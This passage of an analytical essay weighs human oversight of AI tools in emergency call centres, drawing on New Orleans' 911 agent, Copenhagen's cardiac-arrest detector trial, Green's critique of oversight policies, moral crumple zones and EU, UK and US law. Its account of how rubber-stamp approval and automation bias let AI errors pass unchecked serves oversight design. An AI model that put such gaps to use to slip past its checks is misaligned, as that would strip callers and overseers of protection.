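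The most worrying case came after that audit. In the Bourbon Street attack of 1 January 2025, when a man drove a truck into a New Year crowd, the tool answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a person. OPCD's director, Karl Fasold, said in Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* that the control room had the attack recorded as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds. It is unclear why the tool took those calls, unless an earlier crash was on record nearby. The handover worked, and 20 seconds may have made no difference. But the obvious weakness of a location rule is that a new and much worse emergency can happen within 200 metres of an old one.

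### Objections and replies

Fasold himself raises the objection from irreversible harm. In Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026), he says that a mistake on the city's 311 information line is an inconvenience, whereas on 911 "someone could die", and that OPCD would never take that chance. Taken literally, this makes C infinite, so no tool that ever makes a mistake could act alone on a 911 call. New Orleans does take that chance to a small extent, and has a decent reason. Before the tool, someone calling about a heart attack waited behind a queue of people reporting the same crash. A death in that queue is as irreversible as one caused by a wrong output, and easier to overlook because there is no output to blame. This reasoning supports letting software act alone on duplicate calls, where it does very little and the queue is a known danger, but not letting it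 decide which patients can wait.

Another complaint is that callers may not know they are speaking to a machine. New Orleans does not explicitly tell them. Government Technology describes the voice as obviously not human, but that is a weak defence because artificial voices keep improving and a frightened caller may not be listening for the difference. Disclosure would take about two seconds, and it matters for safety as well as courtesy because callers who know they are talking to a machine are more likely to insist on a person. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) quotes an online commenter who asked what happens to somebody who has to pretend to order a pizza because an attacker is listening. In New Orleans, that caller would go back to the queue, because asking for a pizza is not a "yes". But "yes" might be the safest thing to say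 with an attacker in the room, and the tool would then tell the caller they could hang up.

Errors may also fall mostly on particular groups, such as people with strong accents or limited English. OPCD trained its tool on local calls, and the tool sends callers it cannot understand to a person. These transfers turn many possible errors into waits, which is better, but the same people may then wait longer than everyone else. They don't help callers whom the tool misunderstands without detecting a problem. A low overall error rate can hide this disparity. If 5% of callers belong to a group for which the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and it is wrong on about 0.5% of other calls, its overall error rate is about 1%. The decision rule might then favour acting first for most callers but waiting for approval for that group, so a control room needs separate error rates for each group before it lets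 the software act on everyone's calls.

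## The case for holding the organisation responsible for oversight

A third view holds that we should ask whether the organisation running the control room had good reason to think its operators could catch the tool's mistakes, and who in charge is responsible if it had none, rather than whether the operator approved an output. Prior approval and supervision both concern what happens at the desk when an output appears, but by then the organisation has already made most of the important decisions. It has chosen the tool, the threshold for alerts, the number of operators on shift and the time each can spend on a call.

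This view is compatible with either arrangement, provided the organisation has shown that the arrangement works in its own control room. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, reach a similar position from safety engineering. They argue that people's control of a dangerous system depends on alarm design, workload, staffing and training, which operators mostly cannot change. They also rely on the hierarchy of controls, a standard ranking of safety measures by effectiveness. Removing a hazard comes first, better alarms come in the middle, and procedures and training come second to last, above only protective equipment. Telling operators to take alerts more seriously is therefore one of the weaker remedies.

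### What oversight policies ask of people

Much of the argument comes from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green collected 41 laws, official guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that staff must be free to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

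Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve them without checking. Letting people override the algorithm helps only if they do so well, and they often don't. Police in London judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which pushed up detention rates. Requiring "meaningful" involvement is also unreliable, because explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Human oversight is also flawed in principle, because agencies usually buy an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

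This evidence comes mainly from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, but in control rooms it is easier to find out whether a decision was right. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have turned up for trial, while an ambulance crew usually finds out within minutes whether the patient's heart has stopped. Operators could learn from these outcomes if somebody told them. Green also mentions an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. The evidence therefore supports doubting human oversight until someone has tested it, but not giving up on it.

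Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight makes bad tools acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green places more responsibility on the chief and the suppliers, who chose to put such a system into use, than on the officers.

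Green would make an agency justify a tool in writing before using it. The agency would first have to show that the use should not be banned outright. It would then consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Algorithms suit pure predictions better than decisions that require weighing a prediction against other factors. By this standard, a control room might use software to estimate whether a patient is in cardiac arrest, but not to decide who gets the last ambulance.

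The agency must also have evidence that people can oversee the tool. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use. The agency should not adopt the tool without good results. In 2021, Green knew of no policy that required testing the people and the algorithm together before adoption.

The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before using surveillance technology. Under such a rule, Seattle's fire department would have had to disclose its AI analysis of medical calls before starting it. Councillors are unlikely to judge an alert threshold well, but a public vote at least records who wanted the tool and what they knew about it.

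### Moral crumple zones

The Detroit officers fit a pattern that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes in earlier accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the nearest operator.

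One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and kept the reactor running.

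Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose of the stalling aircraft when they should have lowered it. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but CNN's report mentioned this only in its second half. Elish also points to how regulators certify autopilots, which count as working correctly if they give the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots could have failed. Similarly, once a cardiac-arrest detector has raised a correct alert, its supplier can say that it worked.

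Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the Three Mile Island accident worse. Operators are not always blamed, however. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when the news breaks quickly and there was a visible moment when they could have acted, such as a time-stamped alert that they ignored.

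These are a few famous accidents, and Elish focuses more on public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, than on legal liability. The accidents show that the wrong person can be blamed, but not how often this happens.

### A missed cardiac arrest

Suppose a man calls because his wife has collapsed. He says she is breathing, though it sounds odd. A cardiac-arrest alert appears, but the operator has seen many false ones and ignores it. She sends an ambulance at a lower priority, and the wife dies. The log shows that the alert was correct and the operator ignored it.

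The Copenhagen detector makes this easy to imagine. Its alerts were right 17.8% of the time in the randomised trial by Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. At that rate, about one in seven runs of ten alerts would contain no cardiac arrest. The model flagged about 12 calls a day across the control room, roughly two of them real arrests, and the trial hid half of the alerts for comparison. An individual operator would therefore have had few chances to see a correct alert.

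The operator could have asked again about the patient's breathing. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that operators in Copenhagen were supposed to do this after every alert, and were then free to disregard the alert. Asking might take ten seconds, which is clearly worth it when the patient's heart may have stopped. An operator who had time to ask and didn't made a mistake of her own.

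But if she asked and the husband repeated that his wife was breathing, she would have almost nothing else to go on, because the alert gave neither reasons nor a level of confidence. Amann and colleagues, two of whom helped create the tool, conclude that operators could only follow such an alert or not, with no way to make an informed choice. Yet the operator was "in charge and responsible at all times", and probably legally liable too.

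The vendor could have designed the screen to highlight the husband's description of the breathing, or to show how confident the model was. The control room could not easily have added every kind of explanation itself, because the model is proprietary. But explanations might not have saved the patient, since they can also make wrong predictions harder to spot. An accurate confidence figure seems more promising, because an operator would find an alert marked 60% harder to dismiss than one that looks like all the false ones. The vendor's influence also has limits. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the EU's law for concentrating on the companies that develop AI and so failing to adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.

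The manager had the most options. Raising the threshold would have cut the number of false alerts, but might also have removed this correct one. It would have been better to tell operators how their past alerts had turned out, so that they knew roughly one in six was real. The manager could also have made sure the shift had enough people for everyone to ask the second question.

The manager could instead have ordered a full emergency response to every alert. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that this would have caught 54 cardiac arrests that operators missed, but would have required 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. It would have increased the number of ambulances sent out by 2.7%. Whether catching those arrests justifies the extra responses depends on the needs of all the city's patients. If the manager doesn't decide, each operator has to decide alone on each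 call, probably without knowing these figures.

Managers can also see patterns that operators cannot. In the group that saw the alerts, operators failed to recognise 22 of 318 arrests that the tool had flagged. If one operator had missed most of the 22, the problem would lie with that operator. If the misses were spread across the staff, replacing the operator in our example would change very little, because her replacement would probably do the same. In that case, most of the blame belongs to the managers who kept the arrangement, and some to the vendor for an alert that nobody could assess. The operator should be held responsible for not asking the ten-second question if she had time to ask it.

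### Checks that expect overseers to fail

Managers and auditors are fallible too, so moving responsibility up to them might only change who makes the mistakes. One proposal in AI governance draws on democratic theory, which holds that people can trust a government partly because its institutions are built on distrust. Elections remove bad leaders, courts check officials, and a jury has twelve members in case one of them is corrupt. The proposal is to design AI oversight the same way, assuming that any overseer may lack the necessary skill or have a reason to ignore problems. This applies to people who can affect a decision as it is made, such as operators, and to those who review it afterwards, such as auditors.

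In a control room, holding the organisation responsible for oversight would mean having written evidence that operators can do the checking expected of them. A group including a clinician and an operator might set the alert threshold, so that it did not depend on one manager's judgment or budget. The team that bought the tool would not audit it, and the auditors would change from time to time, because an auditor hoping for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Families would have a way to challenge what happened, and the control room would publish how well its operators performed in tests.

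These measures probably work better against bad motives than against lack of skill. New auditors may be more independent but know less about emergency calls, and a group can reinforce its members' errors as well as correct them. The measures also do little to establish how good oversight has to be, so somebody must still decide that.

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* describes how an independent team that included philosophers assessed Copenhagen's detector while it was in use. Amann and colleagues report that the assessment identified the lack of explanations as a possible reason why operators disregarded the alerts. A log of which alerts operators had followed would not have shown this. But Green would want the evidence before the tool went into use.

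### Shared blame, professional duty and small control rooms

One worry is that when a whole organisation is responsible, nobody is. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of many hands and used the Therac-25 as an example because so many programmers and executives were involved. Punishing the organisation may not help much. A fine on a public ambulance service comes out of money meant for patients, and the manager who chose the threshold may have left years ago. The best reply is to name one person responsible for each important decision before the tool goes live, including the threshold, the staffing level and the choice to keep using the tool after a bad audit. Otherwise, holding the organisation responsible could easily produce less accountability than holding the person who pressed accept responsible.

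Operators also have duties of their own, so holding the organisation responsible does not excuse all of them. In Copenhagen, 70% of operators were nurses and the rest were paramedics. A nurse who recognises the gasps of a cardiac arrest has to act on them, however badly her employer has set up the software. Green would reduce operators' accountability without removing it. European aviation law already makes a similar distinction under the name "just culture". As Johnsen and Park explain, it protects front-line staff from punishment for actions that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. The rule would probably protect an operator who ignored an alert in a room where everyone ignored them, but it would not protect one who was watching television.

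The hardest objection is that a control room with a few desks cannot organise an outside assessment like Copenhagen's, which took four workshops with up to 29 people in each, and may not have enough cases to learn from. Copenhagen's emergency service handles about 130,000 emergency calls a year. At its rates, a room with 10,000 calls a year would have about 66 cardiac arrests, of which the tool would flag 56. If operators missed 7% of the flagged cases, as in the trial, they would miss about four a year. If that rose to seven the next year, there would be no good way to tell whether the cause was bad luck or a real decline in performance.

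Small rooms could pool their records and share an auditor, or a regional body could test the tool for all of them. This is reasonable but incomplete, because Green notes that people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details. If a room cannot get convincing evidence even by sharing, then strictly it should do without the tool. For a cardiac-arrest detector like Copenhagen's, that may be a small loss, since the trial found no significant improvement in how many arrests operators recognised. A town with no interpreter at night would lose much more by giving up a translation tool.

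### Where the three views part

People who hold these views disagree about three matters of fact, so they could agree on most aspects of the missed arrest and still run their control rooms differently.

People disagree about whether requiring operators to approve AI outputs improves decisions. Supporters of prior approval expect operators to stop more mistakes than they introduce. Others would let some outputs take effect at once because they think that, for those outputs, the delay does more harm than the check prevents. Defenders of organisational responsibility would not accept either view without testing it in the control room concerned.

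They also disagree about whether a person can judge an output in the time a call allows. If ten seconds is enough, the operator in the example had a fair chance to judge the output, and requiring her prior approval looks sensible. Otherwise, the requirement mostly determines who gets the blame.

The last question is whether anyone can detect that oversight is failing. This matters most to the organisational view, which depends on managers and auditors noticing when operators approve outputs without checking them or ignore good ones. If monitoring cannot reveal that, an organisation could produce all the right documents without knowing whether its oversight works.

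## What the law requires of human oversight

No law settles those three disagreements, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than most in assigning responsibility for oversight. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A control room is normally a deployer. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose.

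### How the AI Act reaches control rooms

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk purposes. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or prioritise their dispatch, and triage systems for emergency patients. A control room may still use such a system, but the provider must test and document it, and both the provider and the control room have continuing duties while it is in use.

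A high-risk tool remains high-risk even if an operator makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for. A cardiac-arrest detector is therefore classified as high-risk whether an operator must approve every alert or the system sends ambulances by itself.

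The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* show how broad the high-risk category is. It includes software that sorts emergency calls by urgency. It also includes a tool that listens to a call and warns the call-taker of signs of a life-threatening emergency, a description that fits Copenhagen's detector. A tool that flags urgent calls still waiting in the queue is high-risk even though a call-taker decides whether to answer them first. A wildfire tool that gives clear recommendations on where to send crews is also high-risk, although staff make the decision.

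Transcription alone is out of scope, even if the software picks out keywords. But a police tool that uses keywords to judge a call's urgency is high-risk. The distinction is between showing an operator a word and telling her what it implies, and it can be hard to draw. A supplier that highlights "not breathing" in red, but not "headache", has already made a judgment about urgency. Transcription software can also do harm without classifying calls, as when the Czech pilot's software wrote down sentences that nobody had spoken. Suppliers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product in two, because the Commission would assess a transcription tool and the call-ranking tool it feeds as one system.

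Forecasting tools can fall inside or outside point 5(d). Software that models how a wildfire might spread, or monitors weather and seismic activity, is outside it if the software has no link to dispatching. By that reasoning, an earthquake warning sent to phones would probably be outside it. A tool that helps commanders position firefighters before a probable emergency is within point 5(d), but the Commission would exempt it because analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm its output.

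Article 6(3) provides that exemption for narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and some others, but never for systems that profile people. The provider must document why the exemption applies. The Commission warns that a provider can't qualify just by adding a human check, yet its own example of an exempt tool relies partly on the commander's confirmation. That tool differs from the high-risk wildfire tool mainly because it works earlier and recommends less, and a supplier could reasonably be unsure whether its own product is exempt.

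It is harder to tell whether voice agents are high-risk. The Act does not define an emergency call, and the Commission suggests borrowing the definition from telecoms law, under which the caller must be seeking help from the emergency services. A noise complaint to Ava, the voice assistant in Snohomish County, would not meet that definition. But people sometimes ring the wrong number about a real emergency, and a European supplier that advertised its agent's ability to spot such calls would struggle to deny that the agent classifies emergency calls. The New Orleans tool answers the emergency line itself and separates duplicate crash reports from other calls, so a European equivalent would very likely be high-risk.

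The guidelines are not yet final. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft on 12 November, and Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even that version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

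### Who owes which duty

Five articles contain most of what the Act requires on oversight.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to suitable people, monitor the system and keep its logs |
| 27 | Deployers that are public bodies or provide public services | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |
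| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, even if it didn't intend to. If a manager set up an ordinary chatbot to rank waiting patients, the control room would therefore have every duty in the table.

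Under Article 14, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also requires that overseers be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, given Green's evidence that training reduces the bias without removing it.

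These abilities come close to the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. The Copenhagen alert would probably not meet the legal requirement, because an operator who sees neither reasons nor a level of confidence can hardly interpret an alert correctly. But the law requires the overseer to have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a provider could argue that a fuller explanation would slow an urgent call.

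Article 14 does not require an operator to approve each output. It gives operators the power to disregard an output, which is compatible with prior approval, and to reverse one, which is compatible with supervision. The Act requires approval only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from these systems until two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because, as in Hawaii, a second check is of little use unless it is independent.

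People must also be able to supervise the system while it is running. A European version of the New Orleans tool would have trouble meeting this requirement, because it answers calls only when every operator is busy. The provider would have to argue that narrow conditions of use and later audits are enough, or the control room would have to assign someone else to supervise it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The support requirement may be the most useful part of the article. Support could include enough staff on shift for everyone to have time to ask a second question about breathing, or regular updates on how past alerts turned out. But the Act does not define the term, and a control room might decide that a manual and a helpline are enough.

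The control room must also follow the provider's instructions, watch for problems, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the summary in INNOQ's *Article 26*. Six months is too short for a small room, where the logs from that period might contain only about two arrests that the tool flagged and operators missed.

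Article 26 requires a deployer to inform workers and the people affected. It must tell those affected that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act has no general exception for emergencies and does not specify when the deployer must tell them. A recorded message would delay every call, and a website notice would reach almost nobody who needed an ambulance. Article 86 may be more useful because it gives people significantly affected by such a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role. It is less clear whether relatives could use this right after a patient's death.

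The impact assessment under Article 27 comes closest to the written justification that Green proposes. Before first use, the control room must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be harmed, how human oversight will work and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the national authority. A public body must also register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the findings. But nobody has to approve the assessment, and the control room only has to describe its oversight, whereas Green would require evidence that the oversight works.

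After launch, the provider has to monitor performance and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, or 10 if somebody has died. It depends largely on the control room, which must tell it when one occurs. The Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction of the system that directly or indirectly leads to a death. In the earlier example of the operator who ignored a correct cardiac-arrest alert, the provider could say that its tool worked and that there was nothing to report. It is also unclear whether each missed arrest is an incident, because a detector with a sensitivity of 84.5% misses about one in six even when it works as expected.

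Who compensates the family depends on national negligence law and the EU's revised product liability rules, not on these articles. The product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They make it easier to sue a manufacturer whose product breaks mandatory safety requirements, but do not help much if the family's complaint is that the control room had too few staff.

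### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amendment came into force that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerned providers' quality management. Providers therefore have no harmonised standard that defines effective oversight.

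Articles 72 and 73 belong to a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so they appear to bind no one before then. The European Union has also given the Commission until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which suggests that providers do not need these plans yet.

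Some detectors may have until 2 August 2028, the deadline for high-risk systems covered by product-safety law, because a tool that helps diagnose cardiac arrest could count as a medical device. Under the draft guidelines, one system can come under both routes, and the amendment specifies which conformity assessment the provider should then follow. Neither makes clear which date applies, so it is safer to prepare for 2027.

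Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system first sold or used before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The first sale of a type and model determines the date for all later units. If a control room bought a unit in 2029 of a detector launched in November 2027, the high-risk rules would therefore not apply, provided the design had not changed significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, both provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

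This has two awkward consequences. A provider may delay a useful improvement, such as showing the confidence of each alert, because it might count as a significant change and make the full rules apply. The 2030 deadline also refers to systems intended for use "by public authorities", without the words "or on their behalf" that Annex III uses elsewhere. A private company running a control room under contract might therefore argue that the deadline does not cover a system made only for private firms. A court could well reject that argument, since the patients face the same risk.

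Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that talk to people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. In Europe, an agent like the one in New Orleans, which does not tell callers it is a machine, would have to rely on that exception.

### Decisions made entirely by software

Data-protection law regulated automated decisions long before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Software that moved a patient down the queue by itself would probably meet that test, because a delayed ambulance can be fatal.

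The rule against solely automated decisions has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The exceptions are narrower for medical calls because they involve health data. Control rooms can normally process an unconscious patient's health data to protect her vital interests, but this does not justify a solely automated decision, which requires explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. Consent is rarely possible on an emergency call, so a European control room that wanted software to downgrade medical calls without human involvement would probably need legislation.

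The harder issue is how much human involvement stops a decision from being solely automated. European data-protection authorities say that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that token involvement is not enough. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision where lenders relied on it heavily. A family might make the same argument about a ranking that dispatchers almost always follow. But the credit case involved two separate organisations, and a court might treat a dispatcher using her own employer's software differently.

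Supervision may not satisfy this rule, because a dispatcher who doesn't intervene when software reorders the queue may have agreed with the new order or may never have seen it. A control room would be more likely to comply if dispatchers had to approve changes before they took effect, provided they gave each change some thought. A separate EU directive places a similar restriction on police when they process data for law enforcement.

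### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with a looser rule, which generally permits significant automated decisions if people can obtain information, make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards suit a refused loan better than an ambulance sent to the wrong patient, because a human review after the emergency would be too late.

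The looser rule does not fully apply to medical calls. Significant decisions that rely even partly on health data still need explicit consent or a legal basis that includes substantial public interest. The law could therefore restrict software less on a call about a burst water main than on one about chest pain.

The 2025 Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A regulation could address Green's complaint that policies leave the word undefined, but a rule covering every kind of decision is unlikely to specify how long an operator needs to assess an alert.

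For ambulance services in England, the more practical rules come from the health service. Two NHS standards cover clinical risk: DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Each manufacturer or organisation must record the hazards it has identified, explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable, and appoint a clinician as safety officer. This gives one named person a clear role before launch, the remedy suggested earlier for the problem of many hands. However, the standards concern clinical risk, and police and fire control rooms have no direct equivalent.

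### The United States

American control rooms have fewer binding rules on oversight. A White House memorandum of April 2025 (M-25-21) treats AI in safety-critical functions of emergency services as high-impact and requires testing, monitoring, trained staff and human oversight. But it applies to federal agencies, while cities, counties and states run most 911 centers.

Medical-device law may matter more for some tools. Since 2016, a US federal statute has exempted certain decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. An alert like Copenhagen's, which gives no reasons, would be unlikely to meet this condition. Many American call-takers are not health professionals, which could rule out the exemption. Whether a dispatch tool counts as a device at all depends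 partly on what its maker says it is for. Still, the condition deals more directly than anything in the AI Act with whether the person receiving a recommendation can judge it.

The emergency-number associations fill some of the gap with voluntary standards, which can become binding if a state or a contract adopts them. In 2015, APCO and the National Emergency Number Association published a joint quality-assurance standard recommending review of at least 2% of calls. It was designed to check operators' work and would need adapting for AI. In Copenhagen, where the detector raised about 12 alerts a day, a random 2% sample would include roughly one alert every four days, and most of those would be false. A control room would have to deliberately select calls with alerts to learn much about how operators handle them.

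Where the law does not require oversight, it depends largely on local policy and the supplier's contract. Intrado's rule that a person must authorise any real-world decision is stricter than the AI Act's requirements for emergency-call tools, but a company can change its policy at any time. A control room that wants to rely on such a rule should put it in the contract.

### Which view the law takes

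The AI Act is closest to the organisational view. It places nearly all its duties on providers and deployers, allows both prior approval and supervision, and requires the control room to support the people who oversee the AI. Data-protection law tends to favour prior approval for decisions that seriously affect someone, especially in the EU and on medical calls. In the United States, a control room can largely choose between the views.

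But the AI Act only partly adopts the organisational view. Defenders of that view want evidence that operators can catch the tool's mistakes, and the Act does not expressly require anyone to test operators and software together. A provider could build a clear override button, and a control room could train its staff, file its impact assessment and keep its logs, without either knowing how often operators reject false alerts or accept correct ones.

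The Act also does not say how many outputs one person can supervise, how long she needs for each, or how many errors she may miss before her oversight stops being effective. Some vagueness is sensible, because a translation aid and a cardiac-arrest detector need very different checks. However, the control room then has to set these limits itself, and it has a financial interest in making them lenient. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and a future standard or court decision might fill the gap by treating this as a demand for measured results.

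## What randomised trials show about operators and AI advice

Randomised trials can test whether an operator's approval improves decisions. If supporters of prior approval are right, operators who can accept or reject AI outputs should make better decisions than operators without AI or the AI alone. If critics are right, these operators should do worse than the AI alone on some outputs. If the organisational view is right, a result from one control room is only weak evidence about another.

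Experiments in other fields offer little support for requiring human approval. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better.

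A full test would compare operators alone, AI alone and the two together. The two randomised trials in the review by Lee and colleagues both compared operators who could see the AI's advice with operators who could not. The AI never acted alone, so researchers would have to estimate from the records how well it would have done.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The older trial, which used a form of prior approval, ran in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Every second during a call, the detector recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. When the probability passed a set threshold, software randomly assigned the call, with equal odds, either to show an alert on the operator's main screen or only to have the moment recorded.

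Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 calls but analysed only 654. They excluded 4,283 because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest. Most of the other excluded calls came through another service or the police, repeated an earlier call, or concerned patients who were already receiving CPR (chest compressions, sometimes with rescue breaths). The trial's main result therefore covers only genuine arrests that the detector had flagged. It cannot show whether false alerts misled operators, or whether operators relaxed when no alert appeared.

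Operators recognised 93.1% of these arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it. If the alerts had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 15% of the time (p = 0.15). The alerts didn't speed operators up either. The detector flagged an arrest after about 1.4 minutes on average, while operators took about 1.7 minutes with or without the alert. Operators gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with alerts and 61.9% of calls without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

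This result is weaker evidence against the alerts than it looks. By a standard calculation, the true effect on recognition could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, the gap between detector and operators in an earlier study. But operators without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points. Operators recognised fewer arrests overall, 77.5%. The arrests that a detector flags are probably easier than average for people too, since detectors and operators both rely on what the caller says.

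The alerts may also have affected the calls in the comparison group. Every operator took calls both with and without alerts, and Blomberg and colleagues note that operators could have learned from the alerts and then done better on calls where the software hid them. That would make the alerts look less useful than they were. Operators who had come to expect a warning might equally have done worse without one, which would make the alerts look more useful than they were.

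A more basic problem was that the servers were too small, so the detector processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 incoming calls (75%). The unprocessed calls did not favour either group, because the software randomised only the calls it had processed. But an operator who relied on the detector would have had no help on a quarter of her calls.

### Why most of the alerts were wrong

The detector had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, which sounds accurate. But only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls concerned a cardiac arrest, or about one in 150. The detector flagged 85.0% of the 1,110, which is about 944. It also flagged 2.6% of the other 167,939 calls, which is about 4,366. The predictive value is therefore

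944 / (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%.

The same calculation for the operators shows how much a small difference in specificity matters. The counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| | Detector | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Arrests recognised | 944 | 860 |
| Arrests missed | 166 | 250 |
| False alarms | 4,370 | 670 |
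| Predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The detector's specificity was only 2.2 points lower than the operators', but it raised more than six times as many false alarms. The detector was better at finding arrests, while operators were better at ruling them out. These strengths could in principle complement each other, which makes the lack of a clear improvement more disappointing.

### If operators had acted on every alert

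Blomberg and colleagues estimate that acting on every alert would have led operators to recognise 54 more arrests and send 2.7% more ambulances on emergency runs. The software had hidden the alert in 32 of those arrests. In the other 22, an operator had an alert on the screen but missed the arrest. Acting on every alert would also have brought recognition forward by about 20 seconds in the arrests that operators did recognise.

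Acting on the alerts would send fewer extra ambulances than the predictive value suggests. Of the 4,283 false alerts, 2,764 concerned calls that received a full cardiac-arrest response anyway, presumably because many of those patients were seriously ill for other reasons. Acting on the alert would have changed the response only in the remaining 1,519. Under the decision rule discussed earlier, there were about 4.6 false alerts for each correct one, but only about 1.6 of those would have led to an extra response. This considerably strengthens the case for acting first on such alerts.

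However, the estimate comes from a post hoc analysis, not from a group that the trial set up. It assumes that nothing else would have changed, but operators who had to send a full response to every alert might have asked fewer questions. It also counts recognised arrests, not lives saved, and some of those 54 patients would have died anyway.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance in Sweden

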